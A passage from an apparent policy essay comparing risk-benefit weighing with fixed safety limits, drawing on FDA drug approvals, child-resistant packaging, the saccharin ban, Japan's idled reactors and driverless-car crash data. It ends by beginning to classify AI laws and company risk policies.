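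The AZT trial is strong evidence that very sick patients would have been worse off waiting for the drug, but it couldn't show that healthier people should take it too. In a later trial of about 1,750 people who had HIV but no symptoms, those who started AZT at once were no more likely to be alive after three years than those who waited. Some activists became more cautious after finding that patients could get drugs sooner and still not know which ones to take. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose founders came from the protest movement, asked the FDA not to rush approval of a new drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial.

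Vioxx is the standard warning against approving drugs too easily. The FDA approved this arthritis painkiller in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. Another FDA official objected that the estimate of deaths came from a mathematical model, but heart attacks are so common that nobody could have directly counted the deaths due to Vioxx.

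It is less clear that haste was to blame. The FDA reviewed Vioxx in about six months, but another six months spent on the original application would not have revealed the decisive evidence, which came from a trial that followed patients for up to three years. An earlier trial had produced a warning in 2000, but the drug's label did not reflect it until 2002. That delay suggests that the FDA needed faster action after approval at least as much as a slower review.

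### The fall in new drugs after 1962

A new chemical entity is a drug with a single active compound that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated how many drugs the new law had prevented by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. In the equation, companies develop more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors grow, and fewer when they already have many compounds to sell. It closely matched the rises and falls of the 1950s and the drop from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. With data for the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Companies introduced about 25 fewer per year than that, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

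Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were useless. Experts rated fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962, and that share should have fallen if the FDA had mainly been screening out useless drugs. Peltzman concluded that consumers lost far more from missing out on good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

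The tax figure leaves out any injuries the law prevented, which is a large omission. Peltzman dealt with safety in a longer study. The low share of useless drugs also depends on which products are counted. The 1962 law made the FDA reassess the drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations or copies of existing drugs rather than new compounds. Companies had introduced about 298 such products a year before the law and 94 a year afterwards. The law probably spared patients many worthless products, but they were mostly of a kind that Peltzman's main count excluded.

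Other economists doubted that the law explained the whole fall. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed several rival explanations. Companies might have used up the easiest discoveries during the 1950s. Better methods for detecting toxicity might have made testing more expensive even without the law. Thalidomide might have frightened companies and doctors away from new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that this fear would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's equation contained only measures of demand for drugs, so its estimate of the law's effect would include the effects of any of these other changes.

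Another defense of the law was that only minor drugs had disappeared, as the FDA's commissioner said in 1974. Grabowski and colleagues tested this claim with sales data.

| Period | New chemical entities | Average yearly sales of each | New drugs' share of all prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | $1.7 million | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | $2.7 million | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | $3.2 million | 5.5% |

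New drugs' share of sales fell slightly more than their number. The share would have fallen less than the number if the only drugs companies had stopped making were ones that few doctors wanted. Sales are a crude guide to medical value, since a lifesaving drug for a rare disease sells poorly, but this was equally true in 1957 and 1971.

Additional data also weakened the explanation that companies had run out of easy discoveries. The economist Martin Baily had built a model that separated this effect from the effect of the law, and he found both effects. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of running out of easy discoveries almost vanished, while the effect of the law remained.

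### Britain as a comparison

Britain offers a better test because it had a similar drug industry and had suffered directly from thalidomide, so any new caution among doctors or shortage of ideas should have appeared there too. It introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963 but didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971.

The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971. Had it kept its earlier lead, it would have introduced about 35 new drugs a year in the later period rather than 16. If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, then by this rough calculation the law accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in American drug introductions and worldwide causes for the rest.

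The true share could be higher, because British companies also wanted to sell in America, so the American law discouraged some drugs that would have reached both countries. It could also be lower, because American companies increasingly launched their drugs in Britain first. This widened the gap between the countries without reducing the number of drugs invented, although American patients still had to wait.

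Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, reports that Britain was still ahead, with 114 drugs introduced there first and 41 introduced first in the United States. British patients got new heart drugs an average of 3.2 years earlier and new cancer drugs 2.9 years earlier.

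These counts of new drugs don't show whether patients got better. Practolol, a heart drug that reached Britain early, damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens before its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. It never went on sale in the United States, so it counts as a British success in a tally of new drugs. Even so, Britain seems to have gained overall from getting useful drugs earlier, partly because it monitored drugs more closely once they were on sale.

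### What faster reviews gained and lost

Congress tried to shorten the wait with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to review most applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that promised a major improvement and 12 months, later cut to 10, for others.

Average approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months. They had already been falling, and *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributed about two-thirds of the drop between 1991 and 2002 to the 1992 act and its 1997 renewal.

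*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to weigh the effects of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts. It estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000. If both figures are right, the acts clearly did more good than harm.

Philipson and colleagues used sales data to estimate that the acts were worth $14 billion to $31 billion, then converted the money into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. Their figures correspond to $100,000 per year of life. Drug companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of the gain. At the same rate, the consumers' share alone converts to 70,000 to 200,000 years.

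A more serious problem is that the estimate of harm relies on injury reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, which capture only a fraction of cases. Philipson and colleagues called their estimate an extreme upper bound because they blamed the acts for every drug withdrawn for safety reasons and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. But their method gives 1,349 deaths for Vioxx, while the lower end of Graham's estimate implies about 38,700. If each death took 16 years of life, as the 2008 calculation assumed, Vioxx alone took about 627,000 years, or 11 times the upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs together.

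That would turn the acts from a success into a failure, but only if a slower FDA would have refused to approve Vioxx. Suppose it would have approved the drug, only later. The acts shortened the average review by about seven months, and Vioxx was on sale for 64 months. If the harm was spread evenly over that time and Merck would have withdrawn the drug on the same date, the earlier approval caused about a tenth of the harm, or roughly 66,000 lost years of life. This is close to the lowest estimate of the consumers' gain and well below the highest. If a later approval would also have delayed the discovery of the danger, the acts may have caused none of the harm.

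A single success can matter as much. In December 2020 the FDA authorized two Covid-19 vaccines within about three weeks of the companies' applications, while more than 2,000 Americans were dying of the disease each day. A few decisions about very widely used products can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones, so an agency's average record is weak evidence of whether its next big decision will be right.

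### Approvals just before the deadline

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. A larger share of the drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems.

FDA officials replied that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the link disappeared when they used the agency's own data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that the conclusion held after corrections. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, by the new figures, 88 drugs were approved near deadlines from 1993 to 2005, with a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13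 drugs, so reclassifying three or four could change the result.

A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), first found that deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. For the most important drugs, the chance of approval in a given month was eight times higher in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, than in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, the chance had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth.

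Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds that the FDA would later add a boxed warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of other drugs later got a boxed warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the near-deadline drugs did. The researchers allowed for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. They suspected that reviewers under pressure had too little time for the last stages of their work, such as settling the label and planning how to manage the drug's risks.

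Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this study too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and said the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the link was no longer statistically significant, and it depended on how they set up the analysis. Nardinelli had also been on the FDA's side in the earlier dispute.

There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but only weak evidence that they make drugs less safe. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, so difficult ones are more likely to still be under review near the deadline. Those drugs might have caused more safety problems whenever the FDA approved them. Drugs that miss a deadline may also have gone back to the company for more work, which would make the comparison group unusually safe.

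Even a real link would not show that the deadlines did more harm than good, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one extra drug in ten gets a new warning because the FDA hurried. Patients might still be better off if the other nine reached them months earlier. A less drastic remedy might be to keep the deadline but give reviewers a short extension to finish the label.

### Approving drugs on early evidence

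Accelerated approval is a more direct test of the FDA's willingness to accept risk than a review deadline is, because it reduces how much evidence a company needs, while a deadline limits how long reviewers can spend on that evidence.

In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed, for more than five years each, 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 29 of these to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and seven were still unresolved. Only 20 of the 46, or 43%, had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had therefore given at least nine regular approval without such proof, often because the drugs delayed tumor growth.

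A success rate of 43% may be good enough for a fatal disease. For the cancer drug in the earlier model, where a success gains 100 units and a failure loses 20, approval was worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeded about 17%. The other 57% didn't all fail, since some companies never ran a trial that could detect longer survival. The time is more worrying, because patients who take an ineffective drug for five years suffer its side effects and may miss a better treatment. The model's loss of 20 could be too low for them.

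Substitute measures can also be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors used two approved drugs, encainide and flecainide, to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial of about 1,500 patients, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on a placebo.

Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how hard it is to weigh benefits when the evidence is weak. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that both would fail. After more data came in, one trial indicated that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, but the other found no benefit. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of patients on the high dose, though most had no symptoms from them.

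In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval on different grounds. Aducanumab removed plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA judged this reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

Critics usually object that the FDA changed its test when the drug was about to fail, but there was a serious case for approval. Alzheimer's patients had no treatment that slowed the disease, and some would accept poor odds of keeping their memory a little longer. The FDA's reliance on amyloid also looks better now than it did then, because a trial of a similar drug, lecanemab, found a 27% slower decline, though this was less than half a point on the same scale. Even moderate side effects could outweigh a benefit that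 small, so the FDA needed better evidence than it would have needed for a possible cure.

Nobody is likely to find out whether the decision was right, because Biogen ended the confirmatory trial in 2024 when it discontinued the drug. Medicare had refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and few patients had taken it. In December 2022, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over confirmatory trials, including the power to require that one be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

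### One trial instead of two

In 2025 and 2026 the FDA lowered several of its evidence requirements. In September 2025 it said that one trial without a comparison group could be enough for drugs that treat some very rare genetic diseases, if other evidence supported it. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one main trial plus supporting evidence would replace the traditional two trials as the default for new drugs. The agency already accepted single trials for many drugs before then.

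Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs that work and 1,000 that don't, and that each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a working drug and a 2.5% chance of passing a useless one. If the FDA requires two successful trials, it approves 810 working drugs and probably no more than one useless drug. If it requires one, it approves 900 working drugs and 25 useless ones. Requiring one trial instead of two therefore adds 90 working drugs and about 24 useless ones, and it also saves companies money and time.

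For the cancer drugs in the earlier model, this is a good trade, because the public gains 9,000 units and loses about 490. For the headache pills, where a success is worth only 2, the public gains 180 and still loses about 490. The supporting evidence that the FDA still requires should help reviewers catch some of the useless drugs. But cheaper approval might lead companies to test more of them, which would make the trade worse. A default of one trial makes most sense if reviewers keep asking for two when the benefit is small.

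The agency also tried to move faster. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, and aimed to review those drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. But it became stricter about Covid-19 vaccines. In May 2025 it said it would expect new placebo-controlled trials before approving them for healthy people under 65.

The effects of these changes on safety will take years to appear. The FDA announced its first approvals under the voucher program in December 2025, only about a year ago. The deadline studies followed some drugs for 15 years, and researchers still argued over a few cases.

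### What companies learn because they have to test

The law professor Amy Kapczynski argues that drug testing produces knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for. Estimates of delay mostly leave out this benefit. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell similarly argue that a veto makes companies test more.

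Merck, for example, ran the trial that exposed the dangers of Vioxx because it hoped to show that the drug also prevented growths in the colon, a use it couldn't advertise without the FDA's approval. If companies had been free to advertise any use, Merck would have had less reason to run a three-year trial, and people might have gone on taking Vioxx for much longer. The results also made doctors wary of related painkillers, a benefit that an estimate of the harm from delaying Vioxx would leave out.

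Peltzman considered whether doctors could trust new drugs more because the FDA had checked them, raising demand enough to cover the cost of the tests and leading companies to introduce more drugs. The fall in new drugs suggests that this effect was too small. But the fall doesn't show how much the knowledge gained from testing is worth, because a doctor who learns that an old drug is useless can help patients even if no one invents a new one.

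Testing requirements can also prevent people from learning about drugs. If Peltzman was right, they kept about 25 new drugs off the market each year after 1962, and doctors never learned how those drugs would have worked in practice. Nobody has a good estimate of how much knowledge the requirements produce or how much they prevent. The value of what companies learn from testing is therefore a reason to distrust precise estimates of the harm from delay, but not a reason to assume that the delay was worthwhile.

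### Evidence about weighing itself

The changes in 1962 and 1992 altered how much evidence the FDA demanded and how quickly it worked, but they did not switch the agency between a risk-benefit test and a fixed limit on harm. British regulators also weighed risks against benefits. Researchers can therefore use these comparisons to study strictness and speed, but not to show that a risk-benefit test works better than a fixed limit.

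Some of the outcomes these studies count are also misleading guides to whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The deadline studies count a boxed warning as a bad result, although arsenic trioxide has one and saves lives. Studies of delay count any new chemical entity as a good result, even one like practolol, which seriously harmed some patients. To judge a risk-benefit test, researchers need to measure benefits and harms for the same drugs, as Philipson and colleagues attempted.

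Researchers could learn more from drugs on which the two tests disagree. Thalidomide is the clearest case. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Any limit on birth defects that ignored benefits would have excluded it. The FDA instead allowed it under strict conditions, including pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant. Brazilian doctors had long used thalidomide for leprosy under weaker controls, and more children there were born with the birth defects it causes. A study comparing such programs could measure what patients gained from a drug that a fixed limit would have banned, and how much of the harm the conditions prevented.

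## What happened under fixed safety thresholds

To see how fixed limits perform, we can follow individual thresholds and ask what they prevented and what they cost.

### Child-resistant caps

In 1966 aspirin accounted for a quarter of accidental ingestions by American children under five. Congress passed a packaging law in 1970, and regulators began requiring child-resistant packaging for aspirin in 1972 and for most oral prescription drugs in 1974. The package must meet a fixed threshold, however valuable the medicine inside. Testers give it to children aged about four and, after five minutes, show those who haven't opened it how to do so. The package passes if at least 80% of the children still haven't opened it after ten minutes. The legal definition, quoted in *Chasing red herrings*, does not require packaging to keep every child out.

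Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, studied deaths of children under five from prescription drugs between 1964 and 1992. After adjusting for the general fall in accidental deaths and for changes in how much medicine people took, he found that the death rate was up to 45% lower than it would have been without child-resistant packaging. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported that this amounts to about 460 children's lives saved since 1974. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* includes aspirin and gives a total of about 700. Both figures come from the agency that enforces the packaging rule.

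In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi had reached a gloomier conclusion. Aspirin poisonings fell after 1972, but no faster than the earlier trend predicted. Poisonings from other painkillers rose, and Viscusi blamed the caps for about 3,500 extra child poisonings a year. He argued that some parents left the caps off because they were a nuisance, while others trusted them and left bottles within reach. Parents also became less careful with products that had no safety caps, such as Tylenol, which wasn't required to have one until 1980.

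Some parents do behave this way. In a set of poisonings described by the CDC, the US public health agency, someone had failed to close the cap properly in 18% of cases, and in 25% the medicine was in a different container. But those figures don't show whether parents were more careful before 1972. Tylenol was also becoming more popular, which would have increased Tylenol poisonings even in careful households.

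The two studies can both be right, because Rodgers counted deaths and Viscusi counted poisonings. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* describes the packaging as a way to delay children rather than stop them. A toddler who has swallowed two tablets when a parent walks in still counts as a poisoning, but is much less likely to die than one who has emptied the bottle. From 1972 to 1975, aspirin ingestions among young children fell by 41% and reported deaths by 63%. That difference can't all be attributed to the caps, because manufacturers had started limiting bottles of children's aspirin to 36 tablets at almost the same time.

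Viscusi's design has an advantage over Rodgers's, which looked only at drugs that came in the new packaging and so would have missed any extra deaths from products that didn't. Those deaths were probably few. Even if one in 1,000 of the extra poisonings Viscusi estimated was fatal, that would be three or four deaths a year, compared with the roughly 24 a year that Rodgers credited the caps with preventing.

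The rule was also cheap. If a safety cap costs two cents more than an ordinary one and pharmacies fill two billion prescriptions a year, the extra cost is $40 million, or about $1.7 million per life saved. The main remaining drawback is inconvenience, especially for people with arthritis, but the law allows patients to ask the pharmacist for an ordinary cap. The CPSC exempts the nitroglycerin tablets that people put under the tongue during an attack of chest pain, because struggling with the cap could be dangerous. Since the late 1990s, most packages have also had to pass a test of whether adults aged 50 to 70 can open them, which gives people less reason to leave the cap off.

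### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Canadian researchers had found bladder cancer in rats whose diet was 5% saccharin. The food version of the Delaney clause did not let the FDA consider benefits, so the rat results alone required a ban.

Critics made fun of the dose, which Time's *Saccharin seems pretty safe* compared to drinking 800 glasses of diet soda a day for life. Congress's scientific advisers gave a good reason for it in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977). An experiment with ten rats can't detect a cancer rate below 10%, and a test at human doses would need a vast number of animals. Many other additives had passed tests at the same dose, so not everything causes cancer in rats that eat enough of it.

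The estimated danger was not trivial, either. In *Sack Saccharin*, a defense of the ban, Park (1977) cited an FDA estimate of 1,200 bladder cancers a year. That is a lifetime risk of about 1 in 2,600 for each American, thousands of times the estimated risk from the cosmetic dyes that the FDA later tried to exempt. But the estimate was unreliable. When a National Academy of Sciences committee applied different methods to the rat data in 1978, its results ranged from less than one extra case over 70 years to more than a million.

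Food companies and consumers, including many people with diabetes, complained to the U.S. Congress. In November 1977, Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which blocked the ban for 18 months, required a warning label and ordered a study of whether regulators should weigh the risks of such foods against their benefits. Congress left the Delaney clause unchanged and extended the delay several times.

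The academy's 1978 report still called saccharin a weak carcinogen and warned about heavy consumption by the young, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Saccharin 'cancer risk'*. A later study of about 3,000 Americans with bladder cancer found that, overall, they had been no more likely than other people to use artificial sweeteners. Researchers also found that high doses of saccharin form crystals in rats' urine that irritate the bladder, which does not happen in people. The FDA dropped its proposal in 1991. The government's toxicology program took saccharin off its list of carcinogens in 2000, as Food Engineering reported, and Congress repealed the warning label the same year.

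The ban would therefore have been a false rejection, but a risk-benefit test might have made the same mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment found that nobody had ever tested whether artificial sweeteners improve health. The FDA had offered to let companies sell saccharin as an over-the-counter drug if they could prove that it improved health. A reviewer weighing an estimated 1,200 cancers a year against no measured benefit could easily have rejected it. Canada restricted saccharin without having a Delaney clause. The more basic fault in the American rule was that it treated cancer in rats as conclusive, so the FDA could not consider whether the result applied to people.

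Congress kept saccharin on the market because millions of people already used it. A new sweetener with the same results in rats would have had no existing users to object to a ban.

### Japan's idle reactors

Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, nuclear plants supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity. In the 14 months after the accident, the country's other reactors closed, mostly for routine inspections, and politicians were reluctant to let them restart. In July 2013 a new regulator set stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, which a reactor had to meet before it could run again. The first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015.

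Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by more than a third in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly. Prices rose most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, so the researchers could compare those regions with others. They measured how much electricity use fell as prices rose, and then whether more people died in very cold weather where prices had risen more. They estimated about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold about 28% of Japan's population. If the death rate was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600.

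Some of those deaths may have had other causes. World fuel prices also changed during those years, and the government ran campaigns urging people to save electricity. The economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. If the campaigns also led people to turn down the heating in winter, Neidell and colleagues may have attributed to prices some deaths that the campaigns caused. But the campaigns were a response to the shutdown, so this would change the explanation for the deaths more than the total number linked to the shutdown. The estimate leaves out deaths from air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuels, which would make the toll higher.

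The 2019 paper claimed that higher electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident did. For the accident, it counted 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation. Fukushima Prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, so the claim now holds only if we extend the estimate of deaths from higher prices in the 21 cities to the whole country. The claim is no longer in the abstract of the version published in 2021.

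Idling the other reactors could only have prevented future accidents, so any deaths it caused should be compared with the deaths it might have prevented in those accidents. If the shutdown caused 4,600 deaths, then to prevent as many deaths as it caused, it would have had to avert two more disasters with Fukushima's death toll, or have a 9% chance of averting one that would have killed 50,000 people. A 9% chance of such an accident is very high for a few years of operation. However, officials in 2011 had good reason to distrust the old safety estimates, and counting deaths ignores the loss of homes and farmland.

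The new standards caused only part of this. They didn't exist for more than two of the study's four years, and during that time the reactors were idle with no fixed requirement to meet. If Japan had announced a threshold in 2011, some of them might have restarted sooner. Japan could also have let the safer plants run while they made improvements, as the United States did when it ordered upgrades in 2012. Japan later gave plants five years to build backup facilities against terrorist attacks.

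### How good a driverless car has to be

The United States has no national minimum for how safely a driverless car must drive. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organization, simulated three possible minimums, which would allow the cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, compares 500 scenarios that differ in when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how quickly they improve.

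Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the lenient rule, which allowed autonomous vehicles sooner, saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

The size of that gain depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road, as a simplified example shows. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year and driverless cars could take over a fifth of all driving. If the cars are 10% safer, they save 800 lives a year, and if they are 90% safer, they save 7,200. Under a strict rule, the public waits ten years for the 90% safer cars. If releasing the 10% safer cars now doesn't shorten that wait, it saves 8,000 lives over the ten years. If it brings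 the better cars in five years, it saves 4,000 lives in the first five years and 36,000 in the next five, for a total of 40,000, four-fifths of which comes from the faster improvement.

Even without faster learning, the lenient rule does better in this example, because a slightly safer car is still better than the driver it replaces. It could do worse if a terrible early crash turned the public against the cars and delayed the better ones by five years, which would lead to 36,000 more deaths. It could also do worse if owners kept driving old cars that nobody can upgrade.

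A self-driving car that is 10% safer than the average driver may not be safer than the driver it replaces. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers drive only a small share of the miles, a sober driver's death rate is roughly 70% of the average, while the car's is 90%. A sober driver who switched to the car would face almost 30% more risk. The lenient rule would save lives if drunk drivers switched first, but could cause more deaths if mostly careful people did.

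### What the crash records show

Real fleets now provide some evidence. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, describes the institute's study of Waymo's driverless taxis. The taxis drove about 50 million miles without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, they had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

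Companies must report much smaller bumps than people do, so the researchers had to judge which of Waymo's driverless crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 64 qualified, where human drivers would have had about 200. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain San Francisco's result.

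Waymo's own figures, which cover 271 million miles up to June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes where 58 were expected, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

Some of the advantage comes from empty cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports to study how severe crashes were once they had happened. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of those involving human drivers. But about half of the driverless cars had no passengers, so there were fewer people to injure. When Jang counted only cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers this kind of objection with data on airbags, which inflate even in an empty car. Crashes that set off an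 airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference in injury rates.

A tougher criticism is that the average driver is too low a bar. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Better equipment therefore explains little of the gap. Drunk driving probably doesn't explain it either, because even if it contributed to 30% of crashes, excluding those crashes would leave most of the gap.

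Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so they would have had about three over Waymo's 271 million. If Waymo had halved the rate, it would have had one or two, and nobody could distinguish that from luck. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. A regulator who required proof of fewer deaths before launch would have kept the cars off the road long after the evidence on injuries was convincing.

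The crash records support part of the RAND argument by showing that driverless cars can be much more than 10% safer than human drivers, at least in a few cities with little snow. They don't show whether releasing the cars early made them better, because no similar fleet was held back for comparison. Waymo began work in 2009 and did not open its driverless service to the public until 2020, so its record is hardly a test of the most lenient rule. Mileage data from its rivals would help, but IIHS notes that they don't publish it.

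In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the next year. Waymo kept expanding. This is only one case, but it suggests that a bad crash can ruin a company without causing a public backlash that holds back the whole technology.

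### When a fixed limit works

The four cases differ in how well people understood the danger, what it cost to comply and what people could use instead.

| Threshold | Understanding of the danger | Cost of complying | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant packaging | Good | Cents per bottle | An ordinary cap on request |
| Saccharin ban | Poor | Loss of the product | Sugar |
| Japan's reactor standards | Partial | Years of work | Costlier, dirtier power |
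| Driverless cars 75–90% safer than people | Good for injuries, poor for deaths | Years of delay | Human drivers |

A mistaken ban does less harm when people have a good substitute. If the FDA had banned saccharin after it allowed another sweetener, aspartame, in soft drinks in 1983, the ban would have rested on the same mistake about cancer, but diet soda drinkers would have lost much less. When the alternative is itself dangerous, as human drivers are, a strict limit can cause deaths even if everyone understands the product's risks perfectly.

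Cheap compliance matters for a similar reason, since it limits the harm from a mistaken rule. If Viscusi was right that safety caps did not reduce aspirin poisonings, the public lost a few cents a bottle, plus any harm from parents becoming careless. If Japan's regulators overestimated the danger from a reactor, people suffered for the mistake every winter until it restarted. A regulator can reduce such losses by giving firms time to comply, if the product is safe enough to use in the meantime.

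A threshold also needs something that testers can measure before the harm occurs. A test can show in an afternoon whether children can open a bottle, but measuring a new car's rate of fatal crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A practical limit for cars would therefore have to use injuries or simulated crashes and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. A similar assumption failed with the heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats but killed patients.

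These cases probably make thresholds look worse than they are. Saccharin and the Japanese reactors attracted researchers and journalists because so much was at stake, while few people study the arsenic limit for toys. If most thresholds are like the arsenic limit, they prevent some harm with few drawbacks and get little attention. But if thresholds have also kept out products that should have been approved, and nobody noticed, those missing cases would make thresholds look better than they are.

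## How AI laws and company policies judge acceptable risk

AI companies mostly set their own limits on risk, even where a law says the risk must be acceptable. A toy maker, by contrast, can't decide how much arsenic to allow in its toys. The table classifies the main laws and policies by the test they use.

| Law or policy | Test | Can benefits justify a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Threshold that each company interprets | The Act leaves it open |
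| EU Code of Practice, most advanced models | Threshold | No |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | Threshold with an exception | No |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Weighing | Yes |
| Meta's 2025 framework | Mixture | Only below a limit |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks | Threshold, partly dependent on rivals | Not explicitly |
| California's SB 53 | None, only disclosure | The company decides |
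| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | "Unreasonable risk" | Probably |
| Proposed federal ban on superintelligence | Ban based on what a system can do | No |

### Medical device wording in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency calls, and another for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's frontier model has to follow the high-risk rules for the tool.

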